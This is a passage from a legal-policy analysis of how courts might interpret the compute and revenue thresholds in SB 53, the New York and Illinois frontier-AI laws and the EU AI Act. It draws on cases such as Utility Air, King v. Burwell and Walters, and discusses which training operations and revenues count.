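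A compute threshold is less arbitrary than a deadline because its purpose favors some numbers over others. If evidence showed that dangerous capabilities usually appear at around 3 × 10^25 operations, a judge would have a reason to prefer that figure to 10^26, and Marshall's point that a court has no basis for choosing would be much weaker. Pollution thresholds are a closer comparison, because a threshold in tons can also fit its purpose well or badly.

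The Clean Air Act requires a permit to build or substantially change a "major emitting facility", defined as one able to emit 250 tons a year of "any air pollutant", or 100 tons for certain kinds of plant. A separate program requires operating permits for sources that can emit 100 tons. Congress had conventional pollutants such as sulfur dioxide in mind. Few small businesses emit hundreds of tons of those, but the heating system of a large building can emit that much carbon dioxide.

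In 2010 the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) concluded that greenhouse gases counted toward both thresholds. It estimated that applications for construction permits would rise from about 800 a year to nearly 82,000, and that the number of sources needing operating permits would rise from fewer than 15,000 to about 6.1 million. The agency considered this result absurd, so it issued a regulation that raised the threshold for greenhouse gases to 100,000 tons a year, 400 times the higher of the two statutory thresholds.

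In *Utility Air Regulatory Group v. EPA* (2014), the Supreme Court struck down that part of the regulation by five votes to four. Justice Antonin Scalia agreed with the agency that Congress could not have wanted millions of small sources to need permits, but he thought this showed that the agency had misread the words next to the number. The Court had held in 2007 that the Act's general definition of "air pollutant" covers greenhouse gases, but the EPA had long given the phrase a narrower meaning in particular programs. In its visibility program, for example, it counted only pollutants that reduce visibility. The EPA could therefore have read the phrase to exclude greenhouse gases from the permit triggers, and those millions of small sources would not have needed permits. The figures of 100 and 250 tons had only one meaning, and an agency had no power to replace them with figures it thought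 more sensible.

The EPA could still regulate most greenhouse gas emissions from stationary sources. A facility that already needed a construction permit because of its conventional pollutants also had to use the best available technology to control "each pollutant subject to regulation" under the Act. Seven justices agreed that the EPA could apply this duty to greenhouse gases. Those facilities produced about 83% of the greenhouse gases from stationary sources, while those the Court excluded produced about 3%. The Act set no tonnage for the technology duty, so the Court let the EPA choose a minimum if it could justify that figure as an amount too small to matter.

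Justice Stephen Breyer, writing for the four dissenters on the thresholds, argued that the majority had invented an exception of its own. Scalia had in effect read the Act to cover any air pollutant except those for which a 250-ton trigger would be absurd. Breyer would have attached the exception to "source" instead, excluding the small sources for which the trigger would be absurd. Neither exception appears in the text, but his would have let the EPA regulate the large emitters that Congress presumably cared about.

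This is a good objection, because reading the surrounding words can involve nearly as much judicial creativity as changing a number. But Scalia's reading settled only which gases counted, and the statutory figures then applied as written. Breyer's reading would have required someone to choose a new number below which sources were exempt. The EPA had chosen 100,000 tons, but it could have defended 50,000 about as easily.

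### When courts have departed from a number

None of these courts changed a figure. The Tenth and Ninth Circuits reversed a comparison and left the 7 alone, and the Supreme Court narrowed a phrase and left the 250 alone. The class-action cases are still useful, because the courts in them did change what the number required. No court has announced a test, but the results suggest that judges will do this only under some fairly demanding conditions:

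1. Applied literally, the provision would work against its own function, and nobody can offer a plausible reason for wanting that result.
2. There is one obvious correction, and it is small.
3. Evidence apart from the judge's own view of good policy supports the correction, such as a neighboring provision or a committee report.
4. No reasonable reading of the surrounding words would avoid the problem.
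5. The correction does not penalize anyone who followed the text.

*Locke* and *Utility Air* fit this pattern. The Lockes proposed a small, obvious correction, "on or before" in place of "prior to", that would have penalized nobody. But a December 30 deadline is workable, and the legislative history did not mention the choice of day. In *Utility Air*, the literal result was clearly absurd, but the EPA failed to change the 250-ton threshold because no single replacement was obvious and a narrower reading of "air pollutant" made one unnecessary.

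How much the last condition should matter is debatable. The Ninth Circuit declared a petition late under a deadline that appeared nowhere in the statute, and only then found a way to let it proceed. A stricter court might have let the workers lose. But the five courts that had corrected the clause by the time Easterbrook wrote had all avoided that outcome, which suggests that judges consider it unfair even when their theory of interpretation allows it.

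### A dangerous model at 9.9 × 10^25 operations

Suppose tests show that a model trained with 9.9 × 10^25 operations substantially helps people trying to make biological weapons. California's attorney general asks a court to treat the model's developer as a frontier developer, arguing that SB 53 exists to deal with models like this one.

The request would almost certainly fail. SB 53 works without covering this developer, because it still applies to everyone above the threshold. There is also no obvious correction. Lowering the threshold to 9.9 × 10^25 would catch this developer, but the next case might involve an equally dangerous model at 9.8 × 10^25, and Marshall's objection to the Lockes would apply. If the court instead assessed danger directly, it would be abandoning the number altogether.

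The developer could also object that it had no notice, and *Spivey* shows how unwilling a judge can be to penalize someone who relied on the enacted words.

The attorney general would do better to accept the threshold and dispute the count. The model needs a little over 10^24 more operations, about 1% of what the developer has already used, to pass 10^26, and SB 53 counts later fine-tuning and other material modifications toward the total. A judge who found those operations in the developer's records would be applying the number as written. This is close to what Scalia did in *Utility Air*, where the decisive question was what counted toward the threshold.

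### A harmless model at 1.1 × 10^26 operations

Suppose a company trains a general-purpose model with 1.1 × 10^26 operations, and independent testers find it weaker than several models that anyone can download for free. The company asks a court to hold that it is not a frontier developer.

The preference for narrowing rules over extending them seems to help when a broad word such as "dogs" or "pollutant" can take an exception, as in Schauer's guide-dog example. It seems to do very little for a person on the wrong side of a clear figure. In both Supreme Court cases, the losing side asked for a narrower rule. The Lockes wanted relief from a forfeiture, and the EPA wanted to spare millions of small emitters.

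The remaining conditions do not help the company much either. A legislature could sensibly want a short report from every developer that trains on this scale, because capability is hard to predict. The court has no obvious higher number to adopt. The surrounding words exempt a specialized system that is not a "foundation model", but not a general-purpose model that merely performs badly. The company could dispute the count, but it would have to remove at least 10^25 operations, about 9% of the total.

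A company whose weak model exceeds the compute threshold might get some practical relief if the attorney general decides the case is not worth bringing. In *Utility Air*, Scalia distinguished such a decision from the EPA's regulation, which purported to make lawful what the statute forbade. By the same reasoning, California's attorney general could decline to sue over a weak model but could not raise the threshold to 10^27. The company's duties would still apply, and so would its employees' protection against retaliation.

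### The argument from *King v. Burwell*

An attorney general who wanted to go further could point out that courts sometimes override words that look clear. Five appeals courts did so with the class-action deadline, and one refused. The attorney general's best authority is *King v. Burwell* (2015), in which the Supreme Court may have saved the Affordable Care Act from a badly chosen phrase.

The Act created online marketplaces for health insurance, called exchanges, and offered tax credits to people who bought insurance through "an Exchange established by the State". Thirty-four states had left the federal government to set up their exchanges, and the challengers argued that buyers in those states could not receive the credits. Chief Justice John Roberts, writing for six justices, conceded that theirs was the most natural reading of the phrase. But without the credits, many healthy people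 would drop their insurance, prices would rise for those who remained, and still more people would leave. One study he cited predicted a 47% rise in premiums and a 70% fall in enrollment in the individual market. Congress had passed the Act to improve insurance markets, Roberts wrote, and a court should if possible avoid a reading that would destroy them.

In a case under SB 53, the argument would be strongest if better training methods had let most leading developers stay below 10^26 operations. The attorney general could then argue that legislators meant to regulate the frontier and that 10^26 was only their description of it in 2025. On this view, a court should not let an outdated description make the law ineffective, just as Roberts did not let four words destroy the insurance markets.

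A judge might well be drawn to this argument, but Roberts had more support in the text. He found the phrase ambiguous in the context of the whole Act. One section required the federal government to establish "such Exchange" if a state did not, which suggested that the federal exchange stood in for the state's. Another defined the people qualified to use an exchange as residents of the state that established it, so on the challengers' reading nobody would have qualified to use a federal exchange. Scalia replied in dissent that an exchange the state did not establish is not "established by the State", and many readers will find his reading more convincing. Yet even the majority thought it needed an ambiguity before it could consider the consequences. SB 53's other provisions do not make "10^26" ambiguous, and its yearly review leaves any update to the legislature.

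*King* also involved a choice between two known answers, because the phrase either covered federal exchanges or did not. A judge who decided that 10^26 had failed would have to pick another figure from an unlimited range, guided only by a view about which models are dangerous. Roberts had joined all of Scalia's opinion in *Utility Air* a year earlier, and he cited it in *King* for the point that a term can mean different things in different parts of a statute. He evidently saw no conflict between reading a phrase generously to save a law and refusing to let an agency change 250 tons to 100,000.

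## What counts as training compute, and how developers could reduce the count

A court may have to decide which operations count toward the 10^26 threshold, even if no court will change the number itself. In California's definition of a frontier model, which Counsel Stack reproduces, the answer depends on the words "trained using" and the sentence after them. That sentence includes "computing for the original training run", later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, and any "other material modifications the developer applies to a preceding foundation model". The same sentence appears in the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), which rewrote the RAISE Act, and in the Illinois General Assembly's SB 315.

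The wording about operations comes from Executive Order 14110, which President Biden signed in 2023 to make developers of very large models report to the federal government, and which is no longer in force. Pistillo and Villalobos (2025), in *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes*, pointed out that the order left it unclear whether fine-tuning counted. A developer could have stopped just short of 10^26 operations, called all further training fine-tuning, and claimed that it never crossed the threshold. The sentence in the state laws about which operations count prevents this when a developer fine-tunes its own model. It applies even after a long series of updates, because the count for each new version includes the operations used to train the versions it was built from. The count starts again only when the developer trains a new model from scratch.

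### Which operations train a model

In training, software runs text through the model to get predictions (a forward pass), then works backward through the model to find out how to adjust each parameter. In ordinary English, "trained using" can be read narrowly to cover only these operations, or broadly to include other computing the developer did to train the model, such as having a second model write practice problems for it.

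The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) count training compute in two ways. To decide whether a model is general-purpose, for which the rough test is 10^23 operations, the Commission counts only compute "directly contributing to parameter updates". For the systemic-risk threshold of 10^25 operations, it generally counts all compute that contributed to the model's capabilities. The AI Act's use of the word "cumulative" and a recital that mentions synthetic data generation support this wider count. The guidelines do not bind providers, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively, but the Commission bases its enforcement on the guidelines.

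The states' definitions of a frontier model contain neither "directly" nor "cumulative". They do contain "include", which in a statute usually introduces examples rather than a complete list, so computing that the definitions don't list may still count if it is part of training. A developer would reply that the legislators left out data generation deliberately, since they named several other kinds of computing and the EU had already published a text that mentions data generation. That argument is fair but weak without evidence that anyone considered the question.

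The table applies these readings to the kinds of computing that developers and regulators are most likely to dispute. The state-law answers are inferences from the wording. The purposive column is based on the assumption that legislators chose compute as a sign of how capable a model is.

| Does this computing count toward the model's total? | State laws, literal reading | State laws, purposive reading | EU guidelines |
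|---|---|---|---|
| Abandoned runs and failed experiments | No | No | No, if only the engineers' lessons survive |
| Generating synthetic training data | Unclear | Yes, if made for this model | Yes, unless the data are public |
| Attempts a model makes during reinforcement learning | Yes | Yes | Probably |
| Training a separate model that scores those attempts | Probably | Unclear | No |
| Low-precision arithmetic | Yes, in full | Yes, in full | Yes, in full |
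| Repeating calculations to save memory | Yes | No | No |
| Training a teacher model | No | Arguable, but probably no | No |

A developer may discard many runs before it gets the model it releases. Read literally, the statute excludes these runs, because it refers to "the original training run" in the singular and each discarded run adjusted a different set of parameters from the released model's. A purposive reading also excludes them, because a failed experiment improves the next model only through what the engineers learned. The Commission leaves such experiments out for that reason. If a run crashes and restarts from a saved copy, the compute used to train that copy counts, because the restarted run builds on its parameters.

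A developer that abandons a training run after it passes 10^26 operations has still trained a frontier model and become a frontier developer, because the definition does not require a release. It would not have to publish a transparency report for a model it never deployed, but it would have to report a critical safety incident involving that model.

Developers increasingly train models on synthetic data, meaning text that other models have written. Generating that text is not training in the narrow sense, because no parameters change. But the counting sentence refers to "computing for" the training run, and a developer that generates a billion worked examples for a run has arguably done computing for it. Because the words allow either reading, a court could properly decide based on the law's purpose, which favors counting this compute. Synthetic data can make a model more capable, and if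 generating it didn't count, a developer could lower its count by doing more of the work before the run begins.

The Commission counts the computing used to generate synthetic training data, including data the developer discards. If a developer generates 100 samples and trains on the best 10, the computing for all 100 counts. The Commission does not count the computing for publicly accessible synthetic data, because it may be impossible to distinguish from other public text. A provider close to the European threshold could therefore lower its count by publishing its synthetic data, though its competitors would get the data too.

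**Reinforcement learning.** A model's attempts at a task during reinforcement learning, often called rollouts, can take a large share of the computing without changing any parameters. The state laws name reinforcement learning, which cannot be done without rollouts, so rollouts count on either a literal or a purposive reading. The Commission's guidelines do not mention rollouts by name, but rollouts closely resemble the unpublished synthetic data that the Commission does count, and they contribute to the model's capabilities in the same way.

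In reinforcement learning, developers often train a separate reward model to score the main model's attempts. The European Commission excludes the computing used to train the reward model. That computing quite naturally fits the state laws' phrase "computing for" reinforcement learning, so a developer that reused its European calculation in California might leave out operations that count.

**Low-precision arithmetic.** Chips can work with numbers stored in fewer bits, which makes each operation faster but less exact. A developer might argue that two low-precision operations should count as one high-precision operation. The state laws give no basis for such a discount, and the Commission tells providers to count all operations equally, whatever their precision. The purposive case for a discount is also weak, because developers use low precision when it does little harm to the model's performance.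 Without a discount, a cluster that performs more operations per second by using low precision will reach the threshold sooner.

The states' phrase "integer or floating-point operations" also prevents developers from avoiding the threshold by switching to integer arithmetic. Article 51 of the EU AI Act mentions only floating-point operations. Read literally, its presumption of high-impact capabilities would not apply to a model trained entirely with integer arithmetic, although the Commission could still designate the model or show that it had those capabilities.

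A large model produces more intermediate results during training than its chips can easily store, so developers often delete some of them and recalculate them during the backward pass. The usual estimate of training compute is six operations per parameter per token, two for the forward pass and four for the backward pass. Repeating the whole forward pass brings the total to eight. A run that the usual formula puts at 8 × 10^25 operations would then perform about 1.07 × 10^26.

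On a literal reading, that developer has crossed the American threshold. The Commission excludes the repeated operations, and excluding them also fits the purpose of the state laws, because repeating a calculation teaches the model nothing. A California judge could reach that result by giving "trained using" the narrower of its ordinary meanings. A developer that relied on the standard formula would also have a good argument that it had no fair notice that it should count differently.

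### Estimates and margins of error

The method used to estimate compute can determine whether a model near the threshold crosses it. The Commission lets providers choose any method and describes two. A provider can multiply the number of chips by the seconds they ran, their peak speed and the share of that speed they achieved. Or it can estimate compute from the model's design, using the six-operations rule for many large language models. The hardware method counts repeated calculations unless the provider subtracts them, while the six-operations rule leaves them out.

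Whatever method the provider uses, the Commission asks for an estimate that the provider believes is accurate to within 30%. A provider that estimates 8 × 10^24 operations may therefore have used as much as 1.04 × 10^25, which is above the European threshold. The provider must estimate the total before the main training run and track it throughout the model's life, so a later update can still trigger the duty to notify.

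The three state definitions don't specify how to estimate compute or what margin of error to allow. If a California developer's estimate were 9 × 10^25 operations with a possible error of 30%, the attorney general would presumably have to prove that the true figure was above 10^26. The developer's own records would be almost the only evidence, and a judge would have to decide which estimate to believe.

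### When a developer "intends to use" enough compute

In California and New York, the words "has used, or intends to use" can make a company a frontier developer on the first day of a training run. They also make it harder to avoid the threshold by splitting training into stages. Suppose a developer plans from the beginning to train a model with 9 × 10^25 operations, release it, and add another 2 × 10^25 in fine-tuning six months later. That developer intends to use 1.1 × 10^26 operations, so it is a frontier developer on the first day.

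If a developer really meant to stop at 9 × 10^25 operations and later changed its mind, the law would cover it only from that point. Budgets, chip reservations and internal messages would show whether it had planned to go further all along. The European guidelines depend less on the developer's state of mind, because a provider must notify the Commission once it can reasonably foresee that the model will cross the threshold.

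It is less clear what happens when a developer abandons its plan. Suppose it sets out to use 1.2 × 10^26 operations but stops for good at 5 × 10^25. It has not used enough compute to meet the threshold and no longer intends to. The present tense of "intends" suggests that its status ends there, and the law's purpose gives little reason to extend it, since the model never reached the scale that concerned the legislature. An incident that occurred during the run might be treated differently, because the developer fit the definition at that time.

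### Two companies, one model

Suppose company A uses 9 × 10^25 operations to train an open model, one whose parameters anyone can download. Company B, which has no connection with A, downloads the model, trains it further with 3 × 10^25 operations, and releases the result. Training the new model took 1.2 × 10^26 operations in total, but neither company used 10^26.

Under California and New York law, B's model is a frontier model. The sentence on counting compute includes the compute for the original training run and later modifications, and it does not require the same company to have done both. The words "the developer applies" describe the modifications, so they do not exclude A's training run from the total.

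B is probably not a frontier developer, however. That definition depends on how much computing power "the person" has used or intends to use, and B has used only 3 × 10^25 operations. A is not one either, because the model A trained was below the threshold. The frontier model therefore has no frontier developer, and since the duties fall on frontier developers, nobody has to publish a transparency report about it or report an incident.

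A purposivist would find this hard to accept, because the model is as capable as if B had done all the training, and B is the company that knows what it added. An attorney general might argue that B, by building on A's parameters, "used" the computing power that went into them. That argument is strained, because people who use a product are not usually said to have used the resources that went into making it.

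The clause that protects B also has a sensible purpose. Without it, anyone who slightly fine-tuned an open model trained with 1.5 × 10^26 operations would have trained a frontier model and might become a frontier developer. Pistillo and Villalobos found more than 80,000 modified versions of Meta's Llama models on Hugging Face at the end of 2024, and fine-tuning typically costs less than 1% as much as the original training. Legislators who wanted to spare smaller companies had good reason to leave out people who only fine-tune models this way. The clause also spares a company that does much more training than they do, but that looks like the ordinary under-inclusiveness of a rule rather than an absurdity a court could correct.

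Law firms give clients similar advice. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) tells companies that only use, host or build applications on other developers' models that they are not frontier developers. B changed the model through heavy training, so this advice does not quite cover its case.

The gap is narrower if B has trained another model with more than 10^26 operations of its own. B is then already a frontier developer and must publish a transparency report whenever it deploys a new frontier model, which seems to include the one it built from A's. The gap remains only for companies that have never used more than 10^26 operations on any single model.

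New York's definition of "person" includes a "group of persons acting in concert", so A and B could count as a single person if they had planned the two stages together. Downloading a published model is hardly acting in concert. Whether related companies could split a run between them depends on how the law treats arrangements made to stay below a threshold.

#### The different wording in Illinois

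Illinois uses the same definition of "person" but leaves out the words about what the person has used. SB 315 covers someone who trains a frontier model "using computing power that meets the technical specifications" in the definition of a frontier model. That definition counts the original run as well as the modifications. An attorney general could therefore argue that B trained the model, that the computing power that went into it meets the specifications, and that who supplied that power does not matter under the Act. B would answer that "using" refers only to the computing power B itself used.

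The text allows either meaning, so a judge could consider the Act's purpose without changing any word. But the attorney general's reading could also cover a hobbyist who spends a few hundred dollars fine-tuning a very large open model. A court that adopted this reading would need a limit, and it might find one in the phrase "material modifications". The word "other" before it suggests that fine-tuning counts only if it is material too. B's training, equal to a third of A's, would surely be material.

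The drafting history does not settle the matter. Two sentences in an earlier Illinois General Assembly amendment to the bill addressed models that one company trains and an unaffiliated company modifies. The original trainer would not have become responsible for the modified version, while the modifier would have been a frontier developer if it met the rest of the definition. The Illinois General Assembly's *Amendment to Senate Bill 315* (2026), filed on May 21, deleted both sentences without giving a reason. Perhaps the sponsor thought they added nothing, since a modifier had to meet the definition anyway. The deleted sentences would not have decided this example, because they dealt with modified versions of a frontier model, and A's model was not one.

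### The European one-third rule

The Commission treats the same facts differently. A's model is at nine times the European threshold, so it is presumed to carry systemic risk from the start, and A has the full set of duties. The remaining question is whether B takes on duties of its own.

In the Commission's view, a company that modifies someone else's model becomes the provider of the modified model only if it significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. As an indicative test, the Commission asks whether the modification used more than a third of the original training compute. The threshold is a fraction of the original compute because additional training uses more compute on a larger model, even when the amount of new data is the same. A company that exceeds the threshold when modifying a systemic-risk model must notify the Commission and assess and reduce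 the risks of the new version.

B's 3 × 10^25 operations are exactly a third of A's 9 × 10^25. The test requires more than a third, so B falls just short, though 3.1 × 10^25 would meet it. It would be unwise for B to rely on this difference, because nobody can measure training compute that precisely and the guidelines allow a 30% error. The test is also only indicative, so the Commission could still ask whether B had significantly changed the model.

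Whether B becomes a provider also depends on what A has published. If B does not know A's training compute and cannot estimate it, the Commission instead compares B's compute with a third of 10^25 operations, or about 3.3 × 10^24. B has used nine times that amount, so it would become a provider. If A has disclosed how many parameters its model has and how many tokens it trained on, B can estimate the original compute and may avoid becoming a provider.

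The one-third fraction reflects a judgment about when a model has changed enough to need a new risk assessment. The Commission believes that the original provider cannot reasonably foresee the effects of such a large modification. Pistillo and Villalobos considered the related question of when fine-tuning should start to count toward a threshold, and proposed a lower figure of 15%. They used a published formula relating compute to a model's test loss, which measures its errors in predicting text it has not seen. By that formula, 14.4% more compute, which they rounded up, reduces the loss by 2%, the smallest improvement they thought one could reliably detect. A third more compute would reduce the loss by about 4%.

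Neither figure is a good measure of danger. A modest amount of training on biological data could matter more for safety than a large amount on poetry. The Commission partly allows for this by making its one-third test indicative. It also accepts that few modifications would currently meet the test and says it may change its approach.

California's vetoed SB 1047 included a fixed rule for developers who modify existing models. It would have covered a model made by fine-tuning a covered model with at least 3 × 10^25 operations, at a cost of more than $10 million. B would have met the compute requirement exactly, but the rule would not have applied because A's model was below 10^26 operations and so was not a covered model.

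### Four ways to get more capability from fewer counted operations

Pistillo and Villalobos describe four techniques that could give a developer a more capable model without raising the compute count. They tested these techniques against the federal order, the EU AI Act and SB 1047, all of which predate SB 53, so the state-law answers below are inferences. Their estimates of the compute saved date from early 2025 and are rough indications of what is possible, because they rely on experiments that other researchers mostly designed for different purposes. Some of those studies are several years older than the estimates.

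| Technique | Estimated saving in training compute, early 2025 | Does the added or reused compute count under the state laws? |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | None, but it splits the total into stages | Yes, at least when one developer does both stages |
| Distillation and other reuse of models | Up to about 10 times | Usually not the teacher's training |
| Model expansion | 20% to 76% | Yes, both stages |
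| Extra computation at use | About 100 times, or 1,000 to 10,000 times in mathematics and coding | No |

#### Fine-tuning in stages

Fine-tuning usually takes little compute. Pistillo and Villalobos worried that developers could continue general training, which takes much more, and call it fine-tuning. The state laws and the EU both close this loophole by adding together the compute used in each stage. That leaves the case of A and B, where different companies carry out the stages.

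#### Distillation and other reuse

In distillation, a developer trains a new model, the student, on the outputs of an existing one, the teacher. The student can acquire much of the teacher's ability with far less compute. Pistillo and Villalobos put the saving at up to about ten times. They also cite two related reinforcement learning techniques in which trained agents help new ones learn. In a study of the first, called kickstarting, the new agent needed 9.6 times fewer steps to match an agent trained from scratch. In a study of the second, called "reincarnation", the savings were 10 to 15 times for matching the earlier agent but only 2 to 5 times for surpassing it.

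The tenfold figure probably overstates what a frontier laboratory could save. Part of the evidence for it concerns the student model's size rather than the compute used to train it. In the language-model experiments that Pistillo and Villalobos plot, the best distilled models needed 60% less compute than ordinary ones, a 2.5-fold reduction. Distillation also requires a good teacher model, which itself takes compute to train.

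On a literal reading, the compute used to train a teacher model in distillation does not count toward the student model's total. The student starts with new parameters, so its developer has not modified "a preceding foundation model". If the developer had instead copied the teacher's parameters and continued training, the teacher's training compute would count. The EU guidelines also require a provider to count the compute behind any parameters it reuses or merges, but not the compute used to train the teacher in distillation. The provider must still count the compute the teacher used to generate unpublished training data.

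The purposive argument for counting the teacher's compute is that the student owes much of its ability to the teacher's training. But one teacher can train a hundred students, and it would be odd to say that each "was trained using" all of the teacher's compute. A New York court would also have reason to hesitate because the original RAISE bill, as the New York State Senate published it, expressly covered distilled models and the amended act does not.

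Pistillo and Villalobos also imagine a developer that secretly trains a teacher model above the threshold, never releases it, and sells only a student model that falls below. This would only partly avoid the state laws. Training the teacher makes the company a frontier developer even if it never releases the model, and a company with enough revenue would need a framework that covers the teacher and would have to report on the risks of using it internally. The student, however, would not need a transparency report. In the EU, the Commission treats a model as on the market if the provider uses it for internal processes "essential for providing a product or service to third parties", and producing the student might well be such a process.

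#### Model expansion

A developer can train a small model, add new parameters and continue training the larger model, which learns faster because part of it is already trained. The studies cited by Pistillo and Villalobos report that this reduces training compute by 20% to 76%, depending on the method. In the EU, the developer probably has to add the compute from both stages, because the threshold applies to "cumulative" compute. The state laws lead to the same result because the enlarged model is a material modification of a preceding one.

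Adding the stages together still leaves out the operations that expanding a model saves. At the top of the range of savings, a model that would have needed 4 × 10^26 operations from scratch could reach the same performance with 9.6 × 10^25, just under the American threshold. Every reading of the counting sentence gives that lower total, because the saved operations never took place. Pistillo and Villalobos would lower the threshold for expanded models, perhaps to 2 × 10^25 in the United States. A legislature could do that, but a court that did so would be changing the number in the statute.

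#### Extra computation at use

Developers can often get better answers during inference, when a trained model is run, by letting the model reason for longer or by having it try a problem many times and choosing the best result. Pistillo and Villalobos estimate that using 100 to 1,000 times more computation per request can replace about a 100-fold increase in training compute. In mathematics and coding, where a program can often check the answers, 100,000 to 1,000,000 times more computation per request might replace a 1,000- to 10,000-fold increase.

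By these figures, a model trained with 10^24 operations could perform like one trained with 10^26 if each request used 10^14 operations instead of 10^11. The estimates rest largely on a 2023 Epoch AI analysis, published before models that reason at length were common. In *Beyond Training*, Ansari (2026) uses the same hundredfold figure to illustrate the problem and observes that existing compute thresholds still do not count inference.

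Inference compute falls outside the state laws on any reasonable reading. Answering a customer's question does not train the model, and letting the model think for longer does not modify it. The purposive concern is serious, because the laws use training compute as a sign of capability and here the added capability comes from inference. But a judge who counted inference would have to decide how many inference operations equal one training operation, and the answer differs between writing essays and proving theorems. The developer also pays for the extra inference on every request, which makes it an expensive way to avoid publishing a short report. If the developer saves the model's long answers and trains on them, however, the compute used to generate them becomes part of synthetic data generation or reinforcement learning and may well count.

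### Avoidance and ordinary engineering

All four techniques have commercial uses unrelated to regulation. A distilled model costs less to run, an expanded one costs less to train, and customers will pay for better answers. Pistillo and Villalobos give OpenAI's o1 as an example of a model that relies on extra computation when it is used, and o1 would make sense as a product even if no law counted training operations. A low count is therefore poor evidence that a developer was trying to avoid the law.

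Shifting compute from pre-training, the large initial run on general text, to reinforcement learning does not by itself lower the count under the American state statutes, because they name both. A laboratory that shifts 3 × 10^25 operations this way has the same total as before. Its count falls only if it gets the model it wants from fewer operations altogether. That would be a real improvement in efficiency, and it would leave a very capable model below the threshold without anyone having tried to keep it there.

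Under the definitions, it does not matter why a developer stayed below the threshold. A total of 9 × 10^25 operations is below 10^26 whether the developer ran out of money, found a better method or limited its compute to avoid the law. Motive could still affect a judge's sympathy, and plans for later training could bring the developer within the words "intends to use". If a developer records part of a training run as "testing", those operations still count and the developer has misreported them.

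The clearest sign of deliberate avoidance would be a decision that the developer had no reason to make except to stay under the threshold. A developer might stop a run early although more training was cheap and the model was still improving, or send the last stage to another company that had no other role. Such decisions are more likely where the duties are heavy. Pistillo and Villalobos put the cost of a 10^26 run at around $100 million, and a developer below the revenue line would gain little by altering a project of that size to avoid a short report and incident reporting. A large developer would have more reason to try if its only model near the threshold could move it into the upper tier.

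Pistillo and Villalobos describe what developers could do but do not accuse any of having done it to escape a threshold. Outsiders would find it hard to tell whether one had, since developers often keep their training compute secret and the evidence of motive would be in internal plans. A regulator that saw only the final total could not distinguish a company that trained efficiently from one that stopped at 9.9 × 10^25 on its lawyers' advice.

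## What counts as revenue, and whose revenue is added

Once a developer has crossed SB 53's compute threshold, its tier depends on whether it and its affiliates "collectively had annual gross revenues" above $500 million in the preceding calendar year (definition as reproduced by Counsel Stack). The statute defines "affiliate" but not "gross revenues" or "control", so a court would have to look to ordinary usage, accounting practice and other statutes. New York and Illinois use the same wording.

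### Which money counts

The definition has no geographic limit, so worldwide revenue almost certainly counts. California's legislators know how to write such a limit, since the state's tax code uses a company's sales "in this state" as one test of whether it does business there. The purpose also favors the worldwide figure, because a developer can pay for safety work as easily from sales in Tokyo as from sales in Fresno. The statement by Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 53, that the law applies "when doing business in California" is about which companies the state can regulate, not which of their sales to add up (hearing transcript, CalMatters, *Assembly Standing Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection*, 2025).

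Revenue from outside AI counts too. The governor's working group had warned that a threshold based on company size might cover big companies in other industries that were only "exploring the use of AI". Trade groups quoted that warning to legislators, who kept the company-wide figure. *More on SB 53*, a newsletter essay written before the bill passed, objects that about 9,100 American companies had sales above $500 million in 2024, including banks, hospital systems and retailers. Very few of them will ever train a model with 10^26 operations, though, and the essay itself predicts that nearly all will license one instead. Counting only AI revenue would also be hard to administer, since someone would have to decide how much of a search engine's advertising income comes from AI.

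AI companies often announce their revenue as a run rate, which is usually the latest month's revenue multiplied by twelve. A laboratory with revenue of $60 million in December has a run rate of $720 million, even if its revenue for the whole year was only $300 million. The statutory threshold applies to the revenue a developer "had" in the preceding calendar year, so the relevant figure is $300 million. It is less clear how to count prepayments. If a customer pays $250 million in December for service over the next year, ordinary accounting would record the revenue as the service is provided. A court would probably follow that treatment, because "revenues" is an accounting term and the legislature didn't write "receipts".

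Sales through a cloud company are harder to classify. Suppose customers pay $600 million for a laboratory's models on a cloud platform, and the platform keeps 20%. Under American accounting rules, a company that controls a service before the customer receives it records the full price as revenue. A laboratory in that position has $600 million in revenue and a $120 million cost. If the cloud company buys the service and resells it, the laboratory has only $480 million in revenue and stays in the lower tier. The word "gross" rules out subtracting costs, but it doesn't settle who made the sale. The law's purpose doesn't help much either, since the laboratory ends up with $480 million both ways, so a judge would probably have to read the contract to decide who the seller was.

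Interest is another possible source of revenue for a laboratory with few customers. At 4%, $15 billion in the bank earns $600 million a year. Most companies report this as other income rather than revenue, and a court would probably not count it.

### Similar wording in privacy and climate laws

The California Consumer Privacy Act covers, among others, businesses that "had annual gross revenues in excess of" $25 million in the preceding calendar year. Inflation adjustments raised the figure to $26.625 million in 2025. The act doesn't define gross revenues or limit them to California, and lawyers generally advise clients to count revenue from everywhere. When legislators reuse a phrase from an earlier law in the same state, courts often assume they meant the same thing. That supports reading SB 53 to count worldwide revenue, although the argument would be stronger if appellate courts had interpreted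 the privacy act's phrase.

California's climate-disclosure laws show how an agency has handled an undefined revenue threshold. Based on revenue in the prior fiscal year, SB 253 requires companies with more than $1 billion in "total annual revenues" to report their greenhouse gas emissions, and SB 261 requires companies with more than $500 million to report on climate-related financial risk. In its 2025 rulemaking, the California Air Resources Board proposed to use the state tax code's definition of gross receipts, which broadly means what a company takes in from its business before subtracting costs.

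The tax definition excludes money a company raises by issuing its own stock and most income from managing spare cash. If a court used it for SB 53, neither the billions a laboratory raised from investors nor the interest on them would count as revenue. An attorney general could object that the Air Resources Board was interpreting different words for a different purpose, and that it has power to write regulations under the climate laws. SB 53 gives nobody a similar power over its revenue definition. Still, the tax definition is familiar and detailed, so a judge looking for a workable meaning could reasonably adopt it.

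The U.S. Supreme Court faced the choice between measures of size in *Walters v. Metropolitan Educational Enterprises* (1997), a case about counting employees. Title VII, the federal law against employment discrimination, applies to an employer that has at least fifteen employees "for each working day" in twenty or more weeks of the current or preceding calendar year. Metropolitan had fifteen to seventeen people on its payroll for most of 1990. But two part-time workers usually took a day off each week, so it paid at least fifteen people on every working day in only nine weeks.

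The Court unanimously counted everyone on the payroll. Justice Scalia reasoned that in ordinary speech an employer still "has" an employee on the employee's day off. He also thought the company's method would make it very expensive to find out whether the law applied, since the parties had spent ten months going through records. Under his reading, the phrase "for each working day" still had a use, because it excluded anyone who joined or left partway through a week from that week's count.

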